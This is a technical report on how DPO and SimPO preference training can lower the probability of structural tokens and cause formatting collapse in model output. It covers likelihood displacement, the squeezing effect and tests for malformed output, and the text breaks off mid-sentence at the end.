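# Over-penalising rejected responses in preference training and the collapse of output formatting

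## What preference training does to a rejected response

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other, and widens the gap in probability between them, partly by making the worse answer less probable. If this goes too far, it can damage the format of the model's output. Suppose a program asks a model for a city and its population as an object in JSON, a strict text format for exchanging data. Before preference training, the model returns `{"city": "Oslo", "population": 700000}` and stops. Afterwards, it puts a friendly sentence before the object, or keeps adding fields until it reaches the length limit without closing the brace. In either case the program reports an error, although a person could still pick out the answer.

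Nobody who judged the answers objected to closing braces, yet training damaged the formatting. The explanation starts with what a language model computes at each step and what the training loss measures.

### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

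$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens matter after the last field of the object: the closing brace with a logit of 4, a comma with 2 and a line break with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the brace's logit drops to 2 and the others stay the same, the brace and the comma each have a probability of about 47%. The comma's probability rises even though its logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

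The model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Such products are tiny, so it is easier to use their natural logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. Its unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −139 nats. A value this low is normal, and it is the size of the change in it that matters for training.

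Structural tokens determine the form of a response rather than its content. They include brackets, tags, line breaks, the headers that separate speakers in a chat, and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token with which a model ends its answer. A word can usually be replaced by a synonym, but a closing brace has no substitute. Every structural token has to be correct, so small error rates compound. If an output has 60 structural positions and the model gets each right with probability 0.999, the whole structure is correct 94% of the time. This falls to 55% at 0.99 per position and 5% at 0.95.

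Very little stray text is enough to spoil an output. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes a model, Gemma 2-9B, that wrapped its answers to maths problems in a markdown fence, the marks that make text display as code. None of its 1,319 outputs was valid JSON, even when the answer was correct. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) comes closer to the mechanism at issue. It examines a common setting that discourages repetition while the model writes by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. JSON has to repeat its braces, commas and quotation marks, so the penalty affects them too. On 200 real-world JSON formats, the share of valid outputs fell from 97% without the penalty to 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Neither experiment involved preference training, but the second shows that lowering the logits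 of structural tokens is enough to break an output, and that validity can drop sharply after weaker penalties have had little visible effect.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, where it learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training then uses triplets of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winning, $l$ for losing), in the notation of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

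The older way to use such data was to train a separate reward model on the judgements and then to improve the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches for the same goal with one loss. The goal is a high reward without straying far from a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. This frozen copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Under that goal, the best possible model and the reward determine each other: the reward of a response equals a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the best model than under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression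 into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference of their rewards. For a single pair the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the number of nats the chosen response has gained since training began, and $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Call the difference $g_w - g_l$ the margin, $\Delta$. The loss is then simply $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

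Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The weight is largest when the model orders the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues included it because they found that the language model could degenerate without it.

The rejected log-probability is a sum over every token of the rejected response, including the correct ones. If the rejected answer gives the wrong population inside a valid JSON object, the loss pushes down the probability of the braces along with that of the number. The chosen answer has braces too, and the two pushes cancel up to the first token at which the answers differ. After that point, as *TAB-PO* (2026) observes, identical punctuation follows different text in the two responses, so the upward push on the chosen answer's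 closing brace need not offset the downward push on the rejected answer's. DPO also sets no lower limit on the probability of any single token in the chosen response.

### One loss, worked through

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small model with ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and measured an average change of −11.90 nats in the chosen responses and −26.35 in the rejected ones. Take a single pair with exactly those changes. The margin is

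$$\Delta = -11.90 - (-26.35) = 14.45$$

so that $\beta\Delta = 1.445$, $\sigma(1.445) \approx 0.81$ and the loss is $-\log 0.81 \approx 0.21$. Before training, when the model and its reference are identical, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. On the training curve this looks like success. Meanwhile the chosen response has become about 150,000 times less probable than it was.

Other changes give the same loss. Only the third row below comes from a measurement; the rest is arithmetic.

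| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Margin | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2.00 | −12.45 | 14.45 | 0.21 |
| −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | 0.21 |
| −100.00 | −114.45 | 14.45 | 0.21 |

The 0.21 is the loss of one pair with the average margin, not the trained model's average loss. The loss is a curved function of the margin, so computing it from the average margin gives a different number from averaging the losses. Mouiche and Bahi give the same warning about the training weight. Because the curve bends upwards, the true average loss is at least 0.21.

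It would be natural to suppose that the reference model prevents this kind of drift, since the derivation began with a wish to stay close to it. In the finished loss its role is smaller. Collect the terms and the margin becomes

$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair. It sets the baseline for the loss but doesn't stop either probability from changing. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) therefore treat DPO as one of a family of losses that depend on the model being trained only through the difference between the two log-probabilities.

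The loss also contains nothing that stops the rejected probability from going to zero. If the chosen response's probability is held fixed and the rejected log-probability falls without limit, the loss keeps falling towards zero. The push weakens to 38% of its initial strength at a margin of 14.45 nats and to a little over 1% at 50 nats, but it never vanishes or changes direction. It depends only on the margin, not on how improbable the rejected response already is. With a single verdict per pair, no finite margin minimises the loss. If nine raters in ten preferred the first answer and the dataset recorded all ten votes, the loss would have its minimum at a margin of about 22 nats, but both probabilities could still fall together.

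How much a fall of 11.90 nats in a response's log-probability affects the text depends on where in the response it happens. If the fall is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability drops by about 6%, which a reader might never notice. If it is concentrated on one closing brace, that token's probability drops from 0.99 to less than 0.00001. The loss and the response's log-probability are the same in both cases.

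### The SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. Their complaint about DPO was that it scores a response by its change relative to the reference, while at the time of writing text only the model's own probabilities count. After DPO training, in only about half of their training pairs did the chosen response have the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO scores responses by that average directly:

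$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the averages for the chosen and the rejected response. The length $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and dividing by it keeps long responses from scoring lower merely because they are long. The constant $\beta$ again scales the scores, but it is usually between 2.0 and 2.5, much larger than in DPO. The new constant $\gamma$, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, is the target gap between the two scores. It is subtracted from the actual gap, so the loss is still 0.69 when the gap equals $\gamma$ and keeps falling as the gap widens.

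So SimPO shares the weakness, and its loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 1.04 when the average log-probability is −1.0 nats per token for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one. If these averages fall to −2.0 and −3.5, the loss drops to 0.13, although the probability of a typical token in the chosen response has fallen from 0.37 to 0.14. Meng and colleagues report that in practice their models stayed close to the starting model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models, none of which is part of the loss.

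### Three things that the literature often merges

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, February 2026) uses the term "formatting collapse" for the damage that over-penalising rejected sequences does to a model, and proposes a loss with a penalty to stop the probabilities of rejected tokens from vanishing. The name is apt, but this definition includes a cause that the paper's tests do not check. The paper reports scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that grade the general quality of chat answers and do not count unclosed brackets or missing endings. From here on, this report uses "formatting collapse" to mean the observable loss of well-formed output after training, and treats the cause as a separate question. Two changes in the model's probabilities also need names, because either can occur without any visible fault.

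Likelihood displacement occurs when the chosen response's probability falls while the loss improves, as in the worked example. Razin and colleagues, who coined the term, call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their simplest experiments used one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at worst from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten runs, and the tokens that gained probability included lowercase "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space. They class these gains as benign, which is right as far as meaning goes, but a program that checks for the exact string "Yes" would mark both variants wrong. The distinction between benign and catastrophic therefore needs to be redefined for structured output, where a change that doesn't matter to a reader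 can break the format.

Concentration is a different change, in which a few tokens, often just one, take up more and more of the probability at a given position. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls one way this happens the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where probability taken from unlikely tokens goes mostly to the tokens that were already dominant. Where the grammar permits only a closing brace, a good model should put nearly all the probability on the brace. Concentration is harmful when the dominant token is wrong, or when the same few tokens dominate repeatedly and the text repeats itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the squeezing effect to such repetition, which is a reason to measure both concentration and repetition instead of inferring one from the other.

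Malformed text is visible to a reader or a parser, but some of its causes have nothing to do with vanishing probabilities. *templar* (2026), a project on radiology reports that used no preference training, lists 115 outputs that failed strict JSON parsing. Of these, 78 were cut short, with between one and 59 closing braces missing. One output contained a list of 1,719 entries, only six of them distinct. Repetition probably used up the available length before the object could close, though *templar* describes this only as an association. Mouiche and Bahi saw repetition loops after ordinary DPO and also after a modified version that corrected the displacement, on average raising the chosen responses' probability instead of lowering it. They attribute the loops to the small amount of training.

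The training data can also teach a model to break a format. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the share of multiple-choice answers that were just a letter fell from 99% to 70% after SFT and to 10% after DPO, because the preference data rewarded length. In the project's 30-billion-parameter model, however, DPO reduced the share of outputs that never closed their reasoning block from 24.4% to 11.6%, and the share that hit the length limit from 24.9% to 12.5%.

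## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of a rejected token, the combined probability of the other tokens must rise by the same amount. The most likely of those tokens gains more than its proportional share, and the probabilities of others can fall even though training did not penalise them. This follows from the softmax formula alone and does not depend on anything specific to language.

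### One downward step

Take a single position in a response and suppose that training lowers the log-probability of one token, $y$. Since $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, there are two ways to lower it: reduce the token's own logit, or raise the other logits so that the sum grows. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its effect, so it does both at once. The effects are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

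and a downward step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$z_y \to z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i$$

The penalised logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta$ times its own token's probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.60 therefore rises sixty times as far as that of a token with probability 0.01. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren explains that the most likely token contributes most to the sum, so raising its logit is the most efficient way to increase it.

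In the earlier example of a JSON object with a city and its population, the model has five candidates after `700000`: the closing brace at 0.60, a comma (which would start another field) at 0.25, a further `0` at 0.10, a full stop at 0.04 and the word `people` at 0.01. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than a real training step but easy to follow.

| Next token | Before | After pushing down `0` | After pushing down `people` | After pushing down `}` |
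|---|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.600 | 0.726 | 0.696 | 0.454 |
| `,` | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.204 | 0.363 |
| `0` | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| `.` | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| `people` | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

If the brace is the correct token here, lowering the probability of the extra `0` helps the format, because the brace's probability rises to 0.726. The comma also loses probability, although no rater objected to it. This does no harm if the object has to end here, but it reduces variety somewhat if another field would also have been acceptable.

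Pushing down `people` raised the brace's probability by 0.096, even though `people` started at only 0.010 and lost less than 0.008. More than nine tenths of the brace's gain came from the comma, the digit and the full stop. If only the logit of `people` had fallen, the brace would have ended at 0.604. Five consecutive steps of the same strength take the brace to 0.978 and `people` to about two in a million. Penalising a token that the model was very unlikely to write therefore changes that token's probability little in absolute terms, but changes the probabilities of all the others considerably.

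Pushing down the closing brace itself is the dangerous case. After one step the brace is still the most likely token, at 0.454, but after a second it falls to 0.267 and the comma rises to 0.528, so the model usually continues to another field. Preference training pushes the brace down whenever the rejected response is a properly closed object.

If the correct token had not been the most likely to begin with, for example if the comma had started at 0.60 and the correct brace at 0.25, each reduction in a rare token's probability would have made the existing mistake worse.

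A short calculation gives the general rule. For a small step, a token $i$ other than the penalised one gains probability exactly when

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squares in the example is 0.434. When `people` is penalised, the threshold is 0.424, and only the brace exceeds it. When the brace is penalised, the threshold is negative, so all the other tokens gain probability.

### Paired pushes and shared parameters

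Preference training also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the upward step has the same form as the downward step with the sign reversed, so the terms in $p_i$ cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected token's falls by $\eta$, and no other logit changes, so the most likely token no longer gets an extra gain.

After the first token where the responses differ, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one no longer have to cancel. In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren tested whether the effect then builds up, using a very small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. He drew the chosen and rejected sequences at random, so nothing in the data favoured any token. Training on chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training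 on pairs, with equal weight on the chosen and rejected sequences, made them more peaked.

Contexts are not sealed off from one another either, because a network uses the same parameters in all of them. The last layer of a language model computes its logits as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and $W$ is a matrix shared by every position. If a step on $W$ changes the logits by $\delta z$ in a context with hidden state $h$, it also changes them in a context with hidden state $h'$, by

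$$\delta z' = \frac{h \cdot h'}{h \cdot h}\; \delta z$$

The fraction is near one when the hidden states are similar and near zero when they have little in common. Penalising the closing brace at the end of a rejected object therefore also lowers the brace's probability at the end of other objects. The increase in the most likely token's probability carries over too, even to contexts where that token is wrong. In a full network, the earlier layers also change, and part of that change can be a common-mode offset, a shift shared by all positions. This offset is best discussed with the limits on how hard and how long the loss pushes.

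### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this redistribution the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a softmax classifier, a gradient step that penalises an output always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. They also say the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and stronger still when the penalised output is already rare.

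In a classifier with 50 classes, where the removed probability went depended on the starting probabilities and on which class was penalised. When all classes began near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the model put most of its probability on classes 5 to 11 and the penalty fell on class 11, the most likely class, the probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. When the penalty fell instead on class 42, which began at roughly 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

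Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, using language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. All of them became less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, given the chosen text before it, and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. That sum rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. Supervised training on the chosen responses had raised the log-probability of those responses only from −130 to −90 nats.

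In this measure, the most likely tokens at successive positions don't form a sentence that the model would write, because each is predicted from the chosen text and not from the previous most likely token. Wherever the chosen token is also the most likely, the two have the same log-probability. If the total for the most likely tokens rises by 50 nats while the total for the chosen response falls, the losses must be at positions where the chosen token is not the most likely one. Closing braces and line breaks in a fixed format usually are the most likely tokens, so squeezing on its own would tend to strengthen them. It threatens the format where the model already tended to write something else, such as a friendly opening sentence before the object.

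Two further observations fit the account. In his thesis Ren repeated the measurement after a random string of words in place of the chosen text, and the likeliest tokens gained there too, so the concentration is not confined to the training responses. And the longer a model had undergone SFT before DPO, the faster its other responses lost probability. Long SFT on chosen responses makes the model more peaked and leaves the rejected responses rarer, which are the two conditions for strong squeezing. (For the same reason Ren and Sutherland suggest SFT on both responses first, a remedy that belongs to the choice of preference pairs.)

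Repeated text becomes much more likely as probability concentrates on the most likely token. Suppose a model has just written a ten-token phrase, and the most likely token at every step is the one that repeats it. Sampling will repeat the whole phrase 0.6% of the time if each of those tokens has a probability of 0.60, and 80% of the time if each has 0.978. A loop also leaves less probability for the EOS token at each step, which would produce the missing endings. Ren prints two samples of degenerate output, one that thanks the user over and over and one that strings together questions beginning "What if it makes you". But he and Sutherland offer squeezing as a possible explanation and don't measure how the number of loops changes as concentration grows. The paper they cite for this kind of repetition dates from 2020, three years before DPO, so loops must also have other causes.

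### Tokens that both responses share

So far the chosen response has suffered only as a bystander. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe a more direct connection, which they call gradient entanglement. Write $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which a small change of the parameters raises each of them fastest. One DPO step then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

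$$\delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|\nabla_w\|^2 - \nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l\big), \qquad \delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l - \|\nabla_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number made up of the learning rate, $\beta$ and the weight of the pair. The product $\nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. The margin grows in every case, but the individual responses can go three ways:

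| Size of the overlap $\nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2$ | rises further | rises |

Yuan and colleagues often found that the gradient for the rejected response was larger than the gradient for the chosen one, which makes the probabilities of both responses fall. In their tests on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, and SimPO lowered the average per-token log-probabilities of both.

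Responses that share many tokens have a large overlap, and the position of those tokens matters. Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to name the sentiment of a tweet. When the answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more probable. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less probable, and its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients at the two contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, while those at the identical words nearly coincided in some cases.

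Their analysis of a single step explains the pattern. Tokens before the point where the two responses differ keep the same probability, and the chosen token at that point gains probability. The shared tokens after it lose probability, provided that the model gives them a higher probability after the chosen text than after the rejected text. A closing brace is such a token. Suppose it has probability 0.95 after the right population and 0.80 after the wrong one. A push on a token has strength $1-p$, so the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.20. If the two contexts are so similar that each push applies fully in both, the brace's logit drops by 0.15 in each.

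With a single competing token, five steps at $\eta = 1$ lower the brace's probability from 0.95 to 0.62 after the chosen text and from 0.80 to 0.26 after the rejected text, even though both responses had the brace right. The gap between the two probabilities widens, so the net push gets stronger with each step. These figures are calculated under the extreme assumption that the two contexts share their pushes fully, whereas real contexts share them only in part. The direction of the net push also depends on the model. The pushes cancel if the brace is equally probable in both contexts, and the net push is upward if the brace is less probable after the chosen text.

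In experiments with "Yes" and "No", Razin and colleagues found that a chosen response can lose probability even when it is a single token, contrary to what the sentiment experiment might suggest. Yuan and colleagues' theory for single-token answers holds the hidden state fixed and trains only the last layer, which guarantees that the chosen token gains probability. Razin and colleagues let the hidden state move as well. It moves towards the chosen token's row of $W$ and away from the rejected token's row, which also raises the probability of any third token whose row lies in that direction, possibly faster than that of the chosen one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The moving hidden state doesn't fully explain why the two experiments differ, since GPT-2 small,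 used in the sentiment experiment, is a complete network too. The data also differed: Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, while the tweets included many prompts for each correct label.

### Gradients near zero

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give a more dramatic account, in which the pressure on a rejected response grows without bound. They take the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. In the notation used for the loss earlier, with margin $\Delta$,

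$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\pi_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\pi_w}$$

As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the numerator shrinks only like $\pi_l^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this is much slower than $\pi_l$ itself, so the first expression goes to infinity. The gradient on the rejected response is also larger than the gradient on the chosen response by a factor of $\pi_w / \pi_l$. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops guiding the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.

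An optimiser, however, doesn't adjust probabilities. It adjusts parameters, which determine logits, and a logit has less and less effect on a probability as that probability shrinks: $\partial \pi_l / \partial z_l = \pi_l(1 - \pi_l)$ for a response of one token. Multiply the two derivatives and $\pi_l$ cancels:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(1 - \pi_l)$$

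This can never exceed $\beta$. For a one-token rejected response that starts at 0.1, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response unchanged, the two gradients are:

| Rejected probability | Gradient on the probability | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 39 | 0.039 |
| 0.000001 | 24,000 | 0.024 |

The values in the middle column grow so large because the loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. A drop from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes the probability by less than 0.001 but its logarithm by 6.9 nats. The gradient that reaches the network weakens, but so slowly that a token with a probability close to zero still receives more than half of its initial gradient.

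The factor $1-p$ makes the pushes on chosen and rejected tokens unequal. A chosen token with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of 0.05 times the pair's weight, while a rejected token with probability 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99 times the same weight. Suppression can therefore dominate even if no gradient is infinite.

Yan and colleagues built a toy model of the process with four prompts and ten possible responses: four chosen, four rejected and two that never appeared in the preference data. The chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each of the two unseen ones. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the chosen responses became more probable and then less, while the probability of the rejected ones fell to nearly zero and that of the unseen ones rose.

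They describe the lost probability as dispersing randomly over unseen responses, which seems to contradict the squeezing effect. The toy model can't show which is right, because its starting distribution is almost flat and it has only two unseen responses. Ren and Sutherland's classifier also spread probability evenly when it started flat. A trained language model's distribution is strongly peaked at most positions, especially structural ones, so the squeezing effect is the better guide there. The most likely token can easily be one that appears in neither response.

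### The curvature account

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) extends the analysis from the most likely token to all tokens. It tracks the residual, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all the probability on the token being raised or lowered. Raising the token's probability shrinks the residual, as in ordinary supervised learning, while lowering it enlarges the residual, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. For a small step size $\eta$, the component of the residual along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ in an upward step and by $1 + \eta\lambda$ in a downward step.

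With only two candidate tokens, the curvature is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. A token's probability therefore falls slowly when it is near 1 and faster as it approaches 0.5. With $\eta = 1$ again, a brace pushed down from 0.99 takes about 47 steps to reach 0.90, but only six more to fall below 0.50. DPO's shrinking weight would stretch this out, but the output would still look fine for a long time before the brace was rapidly lost. Someone who checks a few outputs halfway through training could easily miss the problem.

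Luo and colleagues reproduced the squeezing effect in a three-class toy model. They trained it on class 0, then pushed down the probability of class 1. Class 2 lost probability too, and only class 0 gained. They also tested the explanation using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, so that the step depends on curvature. The theory predicts that, in steps that push a probability down, the usual shift worsens squeezing and the opposite shift restrains it. Both happened in the toy model. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones, and kept the most likely tokens from gaining probability.

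This kind of intervention is better evidence than a matching curve. But the derivation, like Ren and Sutherland's, assumes fixed hidden states, so it leaves out the hidden-state movement that Razin and colleagues hold responsible for the losses in single-token answers. The paper also treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as the same thing. In the first table above, however, pushing down `people` squeezed probability into the brace, so if the brace was the chosen token, its probability rose.

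### Whether displacement is harmful in itself

There is a reasonable case that a fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't matter. The response is one acceptable answer among a vast number, and a model will almost never write it word for word. Raters said only that it was better than another answer, not that a model should reproduce it. If its probability goes to other wordings of equal quality, the displacement is benign in the sense of Razin and colleagues, and Ren's thesis concedes that this sort of behaviour may not directly impair final performance. Yuan and colleagues distinguish cases by where the data came from. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, it isn't clear what should happen to the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response comes from a stronger model or a human expert, as is common in mathematics and programming, its probability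 should at least not fall.

When chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, the effect depends on where that probability goes, and it doesn't reliably go to good alternatives. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself. A few rephrasings are a small sample of all good answers, but they are the first place one would look for a harmless shift. Razin and colleagues give the clearest case of harm. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the chosen responses, but the share of unsafe prompts it refused dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* that a joint fall may also hurt reasoning and mathematics, but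 they rely largely on earlier work for this weaker claim.

Displacing probability is harmless in fewer cases for structured output than for conversation, because any probability that a required brace loses goes to tokens that would be errors. Displacement can therefore make a response's punctuation invalid even when the changes to its wording are harmless.

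## Testing a trained model for malformed output

The training loss can look normal while the format breaks, so developers have to examine the model's outputs. They also have to do this before preference training, because the fault may already be present. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports sampling four answers to each of 60,850 questions from its two SFT models before collecting any preference data. The 8-billion-parameter model left out its reasoning in 64.5% of the answers, and the 30-billion-parameter model in 13.2%. DPO then restored the reasoning. Testing only the final models would not have shown that SFT had caused the fault, and if some of it had remained, it would probably have been blamed on DPO.

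### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The basic test runs the SFT model and the preference-trained model on the same prompts, with the same chat template, sampling temperature and length limit. The settings should match those of the deployed model, except that any serving software feature that forces the output to follow a grammar, or repairs broken JSON before passing it on, should be off because it hides the fault. The length limit should be well above the longest legitimate answer, and the tester should save the raw text and the reason each output ended.

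Some test prompts should resemble the preference data, and others should ask for formats the data doesn't contain. A model trained on chat preferences may still have to write JSON, and damage to its chat formatting can carry over to its JSON.

### Six measurements and their blind spots

The most direct measurement is the share of outputs that parse. A strict parser reads the raw text, and a second check confirms that the required fields are present and have the right types. Neither check catches wrong values, such as an incorrect population figure. If the format only requires a line such as "Answer: B" somewhere in the text, an output can pass even if it repeats itself after that line until it reaches the token limit.

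Measuring the share of outputs that hit the length limit catches answers that run on without stopping. It also works for ordinary chat, which has no required format to check. On its own, though, this measure doesn't distinguish a loop from a long but sensible answer. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as degenerate only if it reaches the limit and also contains repeated word sequences. This removes the false alarms but misses loops that stop before the limit.

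Repetition has a simple formula, which Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, apply to sequences of four:

$$\text{Rep}_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{total number of four-word sequences}}$$

Repetition can be measured as the share of four-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one. The text "the door is red the door is red" has five four-word sequences, four of them distinct, so its repetition is 20%. The measure doesn't apply to text shorter than four words, which has no such sequences. An average of 4% across all outputs could mean that every answer repeats a phrase or that one answer in 25 is an endless loop, so it helps to also count the outputs above some high value, such as 50%. JSON legitimately repeats its field names, so the increase from the earlier model is more informative than the level.

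Near-empty answers need a separate count because they easily pass the other tests. An empty list is valid JSON, stays far below the length limit and contains no repetition. The right minimum length depends on the task, since one letter is a complete answer to some questions. If the prompt asks for reasoning or several fields, checking that each part has some content works better than a minimum length. The count misses long answers with no useful content.

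The EOS test gives the model a prompt and a complete reference answer, then measures the probability it assigns to the EOS token at the next position. How much a fall in this probability matters depends on the format. If a model can stop after every sentence and samples its tokens at random, an EOS probability of 0.9 means that one answer in a thousand continues past three chances to stop. At 0.5, one in eight does, and at 0.1, about 35% of answers continue past ten chances. For a JSON object, where any further text is an error, a probability of 0.5 means that half the outputs fail. The test covers only endings that follow the reference text, so it misses failures such as a loop halfway through the model's own answer.

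The last measurement takes samples from the new model and computes their log-probability under the earlier one. The least probable token in a sample often marks the place where the format broke, such as a comma where the earlier model was almost certain of a closing brace. Averaged over $N$ samples, the gap between the two models is

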